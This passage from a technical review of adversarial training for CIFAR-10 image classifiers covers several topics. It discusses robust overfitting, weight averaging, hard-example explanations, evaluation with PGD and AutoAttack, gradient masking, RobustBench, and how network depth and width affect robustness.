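| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

(The final error for the ℓ2 penalty is uncertain. An appendix to the paper gives 51.4%, but the rise of 8.8 points printed beside it fits 55.2%.)

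Early stopping alone matched or beat every remedy used without it. Adding the remedies to early stopping lowered the robust test error by at most 0.4 points, except for the extra images, which lowered it by 6.5. Stronger penalties could stop the overfitting, but the network then ended with a higher robust error.

The extra images' entire gain over early stopping alone came from choosing a good epoch, not from preventing a decline. Test error in that run stayed roughly level on average but swung over a range of almost 10 points, and the final average was no better than early stopping without the images. The 40.2% could be partly luck, since it is the lowest of many fluctuating test scores, but Gowal and colleagues found a similar gain when they chose the checkpoint using separate images. Adding 500,000 images raised their WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%.

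Training for longer can lower robust accuracy even with early stopping. Gowal and colleagues doubled training from 200 to 400 epochs, stretched the schedule to match, and still kept the best validation checkpoint. Robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 50.16%. When they trained with extra images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it by 1.4 points.

### Weight averaging

A checkpoint records the weights at a single moment, and these move around as each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. Weight averaging smooths out this movement. The program keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update of θ sets

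θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

with τ slightly below 1. Training continues from θ as before, and only the evaluation uses θ′. The weights from k updates ago enter the average with a share of (1 − τ)τᵏ, so the average mostly covers the last 1/(1 − τ) updates. The extra computation is negligible. The averaged network does need batch-normalisation statistics that fit its own weights, which the program can average in the same way.

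Weight averaging raised Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy on the WRN-28-10 by 1.41 points, more than the 1.11 they gained by switching to TRADES. With the extra images, the gain was 0.73 points. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison under AutoAttack and gained 1.12 points on a ResNet-18 and 1.85 on a WRN-34-10. In Pan's comparison of fast methods, only PGD-AT with weight averaging scored higher than Pan's own method, which beat plain PGD-AT.

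Averaging the weights also makes the exact choice of epoch less important. In Gowal and colleagues' runs, the averaged weights stayed near their peak accuracy for about 25 epochs, whereas the most robust ordinary checkpoint was easier to miss. Validation is still necessary, because an average of overfitted weights is also overfitted.

How much training the average covers depends on both τ and the batch size. For their final models, Gowal and colleagues used a τ of 0.995 per 1,024 images, which averages over roughly four epochs of CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues also used 0.995, but with batches of 128. If they updated the average after every batch, it covered about half an epoch. To match the longer average with batches of 128, τ would have to be about 0.9994.

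### Hard images as an explanation

Early stopping avoids the decline in robustness. The explanation for this decline that has the most direct evidence is that the network learns the easy training images first and later memorises the hard ones, which makes it less robust on new images.

Liu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a whole run. The hardest included ambiguous and mislabeled images. The team then trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of 10,000 images. With the easiest images, robust test accuracy did not decline during training, while with a random selection it declined as usual. With the hardest images, overfitting was more severe and training failed to produce a robust network.

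Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images in a full training run. After the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, accuracy on the easy images barely changed. Accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall, and both changes were sharper at larger budgets. In another experiment, dropping the hard images after 100 epochs improved test accuracy in ordinary training and improved it more in adversarial training.

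A calculation shows why an attack makes hard images matter more. In a simple linear classifier, each image influences the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If an attack lowers an easy image's score from 5 to 4 and a hard image's score from 1 to 0, then 1 − p rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for the easy image and from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard one. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this for linear classifiers.

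Deleting the hard images is not an obvious fix, though, because they contain something useful. Liu and colleagues found that adding progressively harder images still improved robustness as long as they used early stopping. Lee and colleagues also found no practical way to determine how many to remove, so they instead soften each image's label in proportion to its difficulty. They report better robustness across several datasets and training methods.

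Which images are too hard depends on the network. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each type, with six training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong at their most robust epochs. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 but 1,559 for WRN-34-10, so wrong labels cannot account for most of the ResNet-18 images. The count does not determine the size of the decline. WRN-28-10 had only 1,697 such images, yet Rice and colleagues' network of that type lost 8.2 points.

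Lee and Chung also tested the role of labels through distillation, in which a network learns to match the probabilities given by a trained "teacher" network. A teacher taken from the best checkpoint of an earlier run reduced robust overfitting, while one from the last checkpoint made it worse. Their theory, proved for a two-layer network, is that training with confident labels on images the network can't learn robustly makes it memorise noise. Ordinary labels are the most confident possible, since they put 100% on one category.

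### Shared features and softer labels

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives a different explanation. Some features belong to more than one category, as wheels do to cars and trucks. They help rule out the other eight categories, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the model can reduce it further most easily by relying less on these features, even though they help it classify new images.

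To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the features for each pair of categories were on attacked test images. In a PreActResNet-18, similarity rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and had dropped by the end of training. With distillation, the best and last checkpoints differed little. This evidence is weaker than Liu and colleagues' because it shows similarity and robustness changing together, and memorising hard images could cause both changes. The two accounts may well describe the same process.

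Both predict that softer labels help, and softer labels do help, though not enough to replace early stopping. Wu and colleagues built soft labels by mixing each ordinary label with the prediction of the weight-averaged network. On the ResNet-18, this raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% and cut the later decline from 5.6 points to 3.2. The final checkpoint, at 47.18%, was still worse than the best one from plain PGD-AT. On a WRN-34-10 that already used weight averaging, the soft labels added only 0.13 points.

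Overfitting is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small robust test error. The proof requires a strong enough signal relative to the noise and a small enough perturbation budget. The convolutional networks in the standard recipe evidently do not meet such conditions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

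### Reporting the checkpoint

A small gap between the best and final checkpoints may only reflect a short training schedule. Zhao and colleagues stopped training ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut, and in their comparison MART, a ten-step method, lost just 0.3 points under AutoAttack between its best and final checkpoints. A method can also have a small gap because it never became very robust.

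In Yan and colleagues' comparison of optimisers on a PreActResNet-18, accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD depends heavily on which checkpoint is kept.

| Optimiser | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.81% | 41.73% |
| Muon | 43.86% | 43.68% |
| AdamW | 39.64% | 38.63% |

SGD beats Muon by 1.95 points at the best checkpoint but trails it by the same margin at the last. A paper that reports only one checkpoint could favour either optimiser, depending on which one it reports.

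A paper should therefore give both results and name the images and the attack used to select the best checkpoint. It should also give the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule, and state whether the score belongs to the ordinary or the averaged weights. If the weights are averaged, it should give τ and the batch size. The baselines should use the same selection rule as the new method. If a paper reports a single number without naming the checkpoint, a reader who reruns the recipe on CIFAR-10 and scores five points lower cannot tell whether the replication failed or the paper used a different epoch.

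## Measuring robust accuracy so that it can be compared

After choosing a checkpoint, the evaluator attacks the test images and counts how many the network still classifies correctly. The count depends heavily on the attack. The WRN-34-10 that Pang and colleagues trained classified 86.07% of clean test images correctly, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack, with the same weights. Comparing one paper's PGD-10 score with another's AutoAttack score can therefore show a gain of about four points even when the two networks are equally robust.

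### Why every score is an upper bound

A failed attack does not prove that an image is robust, because another attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with PGD or any other attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. If two attacks give different scores for the same network and budget, the lower score is closer to the true value.

Different attacks also succeed on different images. Suppose that one attack leaves 55 of 100 images correctly classified and another leaves 54, but only 49 images are correctly classified under both. Robust accuracy is then at most 49%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends counting an image as correct only if every attack fails on it, rather than reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which would be 54% here.

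No fixed correction converts robust accuracy under a weak attack into robust accuracy under a strong one, because the gap between the two varies across networks. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested two TRADES networks that differ in width but share a penalty weight.

| Attack | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 54.50% | 54.23% |
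| C&W | 53.14% | 54.02% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% |

The narrower network scores 0.3 points higher under PGD, but the wider one scores 0.6 to 0.9 points higher under the other three attacks. Wu and colleagues remark that the narrower network is slightly more robust, but in this table that holds only under PGD.

### One network under stronger and stronger attacks

Pang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with a longer series of attacks, all with perturbations within 8/255. The C&W loss in the table is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score.

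| Attack | Loss | Random starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | cross-entropy | 5 | 53.58% |
| PGD-1000 | cross-entropy | 1 | 52.45% |
| PGD-1000 | cross-entropy | 10 | 52.31% |
| PGD-1000 | C&W | 1 | 50.64% |
| PGD-1000 | C&W | 10 | 50.55% |
| AutoAttack | several | 1 per run | 48.51% |

Going from 50 steps per image to 10,000 lowered the score by 1.3 points. Changing the loss lowered it by 1.8 points without any extra steps, and AutoAttack lowered it by another two. These PGD runs used a step size of 2/255. Reducing the step size to 0.5/255 made the attack slightly weaker under both losses, even with a thousand steps.

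### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to fix two common failures of PGD, a poor step size and an unsuitable loss. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
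- APGD-DLR works the same way on a loss built from differences between scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

In the standard version, APGD-DLR and FAB target each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong labels in turn. An untargeted attack tends to push the input towards whichever wrong label is already closest, and can miss another that is easier to reach.

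Adaptive PGD reduces its step size during the attack, whereas ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout. The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the interval allowed for each colour value. At the usual budget of ε = 8/255, this is 16/255. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if too few recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then restarts from the altered image with the highest loss. After four halvings, the step size is 1/255.

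Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. On some classifiers one attack fails almost completely while another works well, and attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images. They applied their combination, AutoAttack, to more than 50 published models. For all but one, they got lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 points.

### Why cross-entropy misses some failures

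Cevher objects that raising cross-entropy won't necessarily cause more errors. For example, suppose one altered picture of a cat gets probabilities of 40% for cat, 30% for dog and 30% for deer. The network still classifies it correctly, with a cross-entropy of −log 0.40, or 0.92. Another altered version gets 48% for cat and 52% for dog, so the network misclassifies it, even though its cross-entropy is only 0.73. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first version over the second, and so miss the error.

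The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss targets the mistake itself. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With z_y for the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

It is negative when the correct label has the highest score and positive when another label scores higher. It is −1 for the harmless cat picture and positive for the harmful one, so maximising it correctly selects the harmful picture.

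The denominator of the DLR loss solves a separate problem, the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged but makes its confidence nearly total. Once the correct logit leads by about 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds every other probability to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD's steps don't change the input. The network would keep most of its clean accuracy under PGD without being any more robust. The DLR loss avoids this because the factor of 1,000 cancels.

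### Settings that shift the score

Many older papers report only PGD-20, and its result depends on how they ran it. Wu and colleagues found steps of 0.007 more effective than the 0.003 used by the TRADES paper and others. Twenty steps of 0.003 add up to 1.9 times the perturbation budget, so from a uniform random start only about 4% of colour values cannot reach the far edge of the allowed range. The weaker result probably has more to do with the lack of spare steps for correcting steps in the wrong direction, since twenty steps of 0.007 add up to 4.5 times the budget.

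Two implementations of the same attack can also give different results. Rice and colleagues found that their own PGD code raised the measured robust error of the TRADES network from 43.4% to 45.0%, and that of their PGD-AT network from 42.3% to 43.2%. The better code widened PGD-AT's lead from 1.1 points to 1.8. In their introduction, they nevertheless compare 43.2% for PGD-AT with the published 43.4% for TRADES and call the results "on par", although the two figures come from different attack code. The robust accuracy of the released TRADES network is 56.6% as published, 55.0% with Rice and colleagues' code and 53.1% with AutoAttack.

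Random restarts seem to matter most when each run is short. Ten restarts of PGD-20 lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public challenge network by almost two points, but ten restarts of PGD-1000 lowered the ResNet-18's by only 0.1. A thousand steps from one start probably find most of the adversarial examples that another start would find.

Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. The Torchattacks library runs adaptive PGD for 10 steps by default, whereas standard AutoAttack runs it for 100. Someone who keeps the library's default therefore runs a much weaker test.

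Smaller choices also affect the score. Rounding the perturbation budget to 0.031 shifts it by a few tenths of a point, and testing on a random quarter of the 10,000 images typically moves it about 0.9 points from the full-set result.

### Gradient masking

A large gap between a network's accuracy under two attacks can be a sign of gradient masking, the false robustness that appeared in Xie and Yuille's mixed training. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the masking can often get around it by switching to another loss or by querying the network without using gradients.

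Gowal and colleagues found a severe case of gradient masking in a WRN-70-16 trained with extra images and the MART loss, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The network scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. That set combined adaptive PGD on both cross-entropy and the DLR loss, with 100 steps and five restarts each, and MultiTargeted, with 200 steps and ten restarts. Pang and colleagues' networks lost four to five points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack, so a drop of more than ten needs an explanation. Gowal and colleagues call this case extreme and describe MART's masking as generally moderate.

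They also produced masking by changing only the loss that the inner attack maximises. The table gives results for PGD-AT on a WRN-28-10. The margin loss, like the C&W loss, compares the correct label's logit with the highest logit among the wrong labels.

| Loss in the training attack | PGD-40 on the margin loss | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |

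Training on the margin loss raises robust accuracy by 0.9 points when measured with PGD-40 alone, but lowers it by 2.0 points under the stronger attacks. The PGD-40 test used the same loss as the training attack, which Carlini and colleagues warn against because a network can overfit to the attack it was trained on.

### Checks that reveal it

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks whose relative strength is predictable. If the attacks rank in an unexpected order, this suggests that the gradients are unreliable or that the evaluator has set up an attack badly.

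| Comparison | What to expect |
|---|---|
| PGD against a one-step attack | PGD leaves lower accuracy |
| Twice as many steps | Almost no further drop |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy keeps falling, eventually to zero |
| PGD against a gradient-free attack | PGD leaves lower accuracy |
| PGD against changes computed on a similar network | PGD leaves lower accuracy |
| PGD against 10,000 or more random noise patterns per image | PGD leaves lower accuracy |

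PGD and the gradient-free attack should also be compared image by image. If the gradient-free attack succeeds on many images where PGD fails, there may be a problem that the averages don't show.

Gradient-free attacks should leave higher accuracy than PGD, and a lower figure can be a warning sign. On Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, the gradient-free attack SPSA left 61.69% accuracy after 10,000 iterations, well above the 52.45% under PGD-1000. RayS, which also works without gradients, left 53.34%, slightly below the 53.58% under PGD-10. This is probably because ten steps were too few, since PGD-1000 and AutoAttack both left lower accuracy than RayS.

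A failed check can also come from the attack's settings, as it probably did with Rajhans and Khawarev's very short PGD steps.

Passing every check does not prove robustness, and Carlini and colleagues stress that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient. Smooth attack curves are even weaker evidence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tracked PGD on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of PGD steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better.

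### RobustBench and the limits of AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its common test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say they wanted a standard procedure because robustness evaluation is error-prone and likely to overestimate robustness. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the standard budget is 8/255. The rules exclude classifiers whose gradients with respect to the pixels are generally zero, classifiers with random outputs, and classifiers that run an optimisation at test time, because AutoAttack's fixed settings could badly misjudge them.

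The leaderboard also lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which counted more than 120 models. If a stronger attack makes a model misclassify more images, the leaderboard can record the lower accuracy without changing the test that all entries share.

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticises it for including only robust models. Without ordinarily trained networks for comparison, readers cannot tell how much each defence lowers clean accuracy.

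*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoAttack to test a classifier outside RobustBench's rules, a network that starts from a random internal state. Without adversarial training, the network reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack's version for random classifiers, which averaged over 20 random draws. The paper treats standard leaderboard scores only as context because the tests do not match.

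Their comparison includes DiffPure, which cleans images with a random denoising process before classifying them. It scored 71.29% under the same random version. But *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Kassis and colleagues broke this kind of defence in 2025 by computing its gradients correctly and sampling its randomness properly. A high score under the random version is therefore weak evidence by itself, though Habibi and colleagues also added gradient-free and transfer attacks.

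Gradient attacks can also fail against a deterministic classifier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tested a classifier whose internal state can switch abruptly after a tiny change to the image. Wang expected standard gradient attacks to make this classifier look more robust than it is, and therefore added attacks computed on several substitute networks to AutoAttack.

For PGD-AT, the more relevant criticism concerns ordinary networks. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES masks gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. It is therefore unsafe to treat AutoAttack's score as the true robust accuracy. How much these results would change comparisons depends on how much further accuracy drops, which cannot be determined from the count of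 16.

Some evidence suggests that the drop is small for well-behaved networks. Gowal and colleagues compared their own set of attacks with AutoAttack on four adversarially trained networks, and their attacks gave scores only 0.04 to 0.06 points lower. But both sets include adaptive PGD, so both could fail on the same images. AutoAttack is still a sensible common benchmark for deterministic PGD-AT networks, as long as unusual designs are also tested with attacks made for them.

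Faster substitutes for AutoAttack are better suited to screening. Talluri reports a measure whose rankings of networks have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. At 0.81, without ties, the two rankings would still disagree on the order of nearly one in ten pairs of networks.

### A minimal protocol

For a PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10, the following steps give a score that others can compare with their own:

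1. Load the checkpoint chosen on held-out images and put the network in eval mode. Set ε to 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and check the largest change in the attacked images.
2. Measure clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images.
3. Run PGD-20 with steps of 2/255 and five random starts. Repeat with 40 steps to see whether the score still falls.
4. Run the standard version of AutoAttack from its authors' code on all 10,000 images, and use this as the main robust accuracy.
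5. Compare PGD with FGSM and Square Attack, image by image. Raise the budget to 128/255, where accuracy should be close to zero.
6. Investigate any failed check or unusually large gap between PGD and AutoAttack. If the network has random or non-differentiable parts, design an attack for them.
7. Test the baselines in the same way, using their released weights where possible.
8. Publish the weights, the code and every attack setting.

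Releasing the weights saves other researchers a great deal of work. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-examined several published defences and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

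## Changing the network: from PreActResNet-18 to large WideResNets

A larger network usually reaches a higher robust accuracy under the same recipe. Moving from PreActResNet-18 to the usual large WideResNet multiplies the computation per image by about ten and adds three to four points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A badly chosen weight decay or checkpoint has a larger effect than that, so comparisons between networks are only informative when everything else stays the same.

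### The two standard designs

PreActResNet-18 starts with a convolution that turns the image into 64 channels, each the output of one filter. Eight blocks follow, in four groups of two, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Each block has two 3 by 3 convolutions in the pre-activation order, plus a shortcut. The last three groups each begin by halving the height and width of the channels. The network then averages each channel and passes the 512 averages to a linear layer, which produces the ten scores. The 18 layers are the first convolution, the sixteen convolutions in the blocks and the linear layer.

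A WideResNet uses the same kind of block but has three groups, with 16w, 32w and 64w channels, where w is the width factor. At w = 10 these are 160, 320 and 640. A 3 by 3 convolution from c channels to c channels has 9c² weights, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Extra depth adds fewer parameters. One more block in each group adds about 97,000w² weights, or 9.7 million at w = 10.

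| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 0.6 billion |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 5.2 billion |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 6.7 billion |
| WRN-34-20 | 186 million | 27 billion |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 39 billion |

The parameter counts for WRN-28-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 come from Gowal and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from the layer sizes. The last column is for one forward pass. PGD-AT repeats that pass for every attack step, so the differences between the rows matter far more than in ordinary training.

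PreActResNet-18 and WideResNets became the usual choices mostly for convenience and comparability. Rice and colleagues used PreActResNet-18 for most of their CIFAR experiments, which fit on one consumer graphics card, and switched to a WideResNet to compare their results with TRADES. Gowal and colleagues chose WideResNets for consistency with earlier work. Neither group had first shown that these designs were the best for adversarial training.

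The architecture names reported for these networks are not always reliable. Rice and colleagues say that their large network has depth 28 and width 10, and that TRADES used the same architecture. The AutoAttack leaderboard, as Wu and colleagues reproduce it, lists the TRADES network as a WRN-34-10 and Rice and colleagues' as a WRN-34-20, which would have about five times as many parameters as a WRN-28-10. Counting the parameters after loading released weights is a useful check when comparing against them.

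### Comparisons within one code base

Rice and colleagues got 53.3% accuracy under PGD-10 with PreActResNet-18 and 56.8% with their WideResNet. Both figures come from the checkpoint with the best test score, so the selection doesn't obviously favour either network.

Pang and colleagues trained a wider range of designs with one set of hyperparameters.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
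| DPN-26 | 83.67% | 53.88% | 48.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 54.01% | 48.72% |
| GoogLeNet | 83.97% | 53.76% | 48.73% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 56.22% | 51.58% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

The first four networks differ considerably in design, but their AutoAttack scores are within 0.23 points of each other. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

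Each layer of DenseNet-121 receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same group, so the network needs few parameters. It has fewer than ResNet-18 but scores three points higher, within 0.6 points of WRN-34-10. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of robustness. Pang and colleagues recommend architectures with residual connections and note that DenseNet saves memory but may take longer to run.

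WRN-34-20 has four times the parameters of WRN-34-10 and scores 1.1 points higher. A poor choice of weight decay can easily hide a gain that small. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, WRN-34-10 scored two points below the much smaller ResNet-18 trained with the usual weight decay.

### When a network is too small

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image from the boxes around images of other categories, which may require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

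On MNIST, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size. The first version had two filters in its first convolution, four in the second and a layer of 64 units. The small networks could learn to classify digits in ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they gave the same answer for every image.

The min-max objective explains why this can happen. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A small network that classifies most clean digits correctly has a higher worst-case loss, about 3.0, if an attacker can push the probability of the correct label down to 5%. Training minimises the worst-case loss, so the first network is the better solution even though it is useless as a classifier. A robust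 accuracy stuck near 10% can therefore mean that the network is too small for the budget, though a programming error could produce the same number.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with the version ten times as wide.

| Network | Training images | Clean | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Clean | 92.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Ten times as wide | Clean | 95.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
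| Standard width | PGD-attacked | 79.4% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Ten times as wide | PGD-attacked | 87.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Making a network larger gives almost no protection against PGD without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1. The attack made the narrow network misclassify about 45% of the images it had classified correctly, and the wide network nearly 48%. So the wide network was more accurate under attack because it classified more clean images correctly, not because its predictions were harder to change.

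Width helped more against an attacker without access to the weights. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 57.7% for the narrow network and 64.2% for the wide one. This 6.5-point gain is more than twice the gain under the white-box version.

### Depth and width

Gowal and colleagues were the first to vary depth and width separately in a controlled way for WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained all the networks using plain PGD-AT with the same settings. The table gives robust accuracy under their combined attacks. The number after the slash is the result with 500,000 extra training images.

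| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

They emphasise the comparison between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20. Both took roughly five hours to train, and their layer sizes imply almost the same number of parameters, about 147 and 146 million respectively. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust without the extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

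Averages over the grid lead to a similar conclusion and depend less on single runs. Without extra images, going from depth 28 to 46 adds 1.2 points and multiplies the parameters by about 1.8, while going from width 10 to 20 adds 1.3 points and multiplies them by four. Increasing depth therefore gives nearly the same gain with far fewer parameters. With the extra images, however, depth adds 1.0 points and width adds 1.8, so wider networks seem to make better use of more data.

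Individual scores in the grid are less reliable, because most are the better of only two runs. There are also small reversals, such as WRN-34-15 scoring below WRN-34-10. Without extra images, the smallest and largest networks differ by only 2.4 points.

Their final models gained more from changes in training than from a larger network. A WRN-34-20 with plain PGD-AT scored 52.91%. The same network with TRADES, weight averaging and a smooth activation scored 56.86% under AutoAttack, about four points higher. Replacing it with a WRN-70-16, which needs nearly 50% more computation per image, raised the score by another third of a point, to 57.20%.

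Rice and colleagues also varied the width and found that robust overfitting occurs in large networks too. At every width they tried, the final checkpoint was much less robust than the best one. As width increased, the robust error at the final checkpoint fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent that also occurs in ordinary training, while the error at the best checkpoint kept falling. A larger network therefore needs early stopping just as much as a small one.

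### Why extra width sometimes fails to help

Wu and colleagues found a case where the wider network did no better. They trained 34-layer WideResNets with TRADES and measured clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what they call perturbation stability. An image is stable if no allowed change to it alters the network's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong. A robust image is both stable and correctly classified.

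In the table, λ is the weight on the TRADES penalty, and the attack is PGD-20. The original TRADES setting is λ = 6.

| Width | Clean, λ = 6 | Stable, λ = 6 | Robust, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At a fixed λ, clean accuracy rises with width and stability falls. Between widths 1 and 5, the gain in clean accuracy far outweighs the loss of stability. Between 5 and 10, clean accuracy barely rises, and the two effects cancel. Robust accuracy drops by 0.27 points, less than the spread between the three runs, so the table supports the claim that width 10 is no better than width 5, but not that it is worse. When λ is tuned for each network, the widest one is ahead again by 0.8 points, and it also leads under the C&W, FAB and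 Square attacks.

The same trade-off explains the collapsed MNIST networks. If a network always gives the same answer, an attack can't change that answer, but it is rarely right. Adversarial training must trade some of that stability for accuracy, and λ sets how much.

Plain PGD-AT has no λ, but one can add it by splitting the loss on an attacked image into the clean loss and the increase caused by the attack, then weighting the increase by λ. PGD-AT gives the two parts equal weight. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on the increase, accuracy under PGD-20 at width 10 rose from 50.12% to 55.78%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Two was the largest weight they tried, so the best value could be higher. However, their baseline was low. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 56.60% under PGD-10 with the ordinary loss, and a better weight decay might have produced part of the gain.

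Wu and colleagues explain this by how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. If the gradient of the loss, measured in the norm that matches the budget, never exceeds L within the budget, the attack can raise the loss by at most εL. They prove that the gradient's Euclidean length is at most of order √(mH) for a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each, so making the network ten times as wide makes the bound about three times as large.

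The proof gives only an upper bound, which does not by itself show that the gradient grows. It also assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values, but the networks in the standard recipe are convolutional and their weights move far from those values. The bound grows with depth exactly as it does with width, yet Gowal and colleagues' deeper networks were more robust. Wu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. They recorded the largest gradient over the ten attack steps throughout training and found that it was larger in wider networks.

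Pang and colleagues' results fit the practical conclusion. Widening the network from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 added 1.1 points under AutoAttack for PGD-AT. For TRADES at 8/255 with the same weight decay, it added only 0.4 or 0.6 points, depending on the normalisation mode. With the rounded budget of 0.031, the wider TRADES network scored 0.2 points lower. An unchanged penalty weight would produce small gains like these for TRADES.

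### Settings to revisit when the network changes

The first is the TRADES penalty. Researchers often tune it on a small network, because that is cheap, and then copy the value to a large one. Wu and colleagues propose copying a ratio instead. They train a thin network, find its best λ, and record the ratio ζ of the clean loss to the penalty at the end of training. While the wide network trains, each update changes λ by

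λ ← max( λ + 0.1 · (ζ − clean loss / penalty), 0 )

If the penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, the ratio falls below ζ and λ goes up. On a WRN-34-10, λ settled at 16.4 and gave 56.46% accuracy under PGD-20, against 56.43% for the best of six hand-picked values, and took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. The AutoAttack score of 54.73% was 1.65 points above the released TRADES network, but Pang and colleagues had got 54.64% just by raising the weight decay, though with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031. Neither result shows how much the two changes would gain together.

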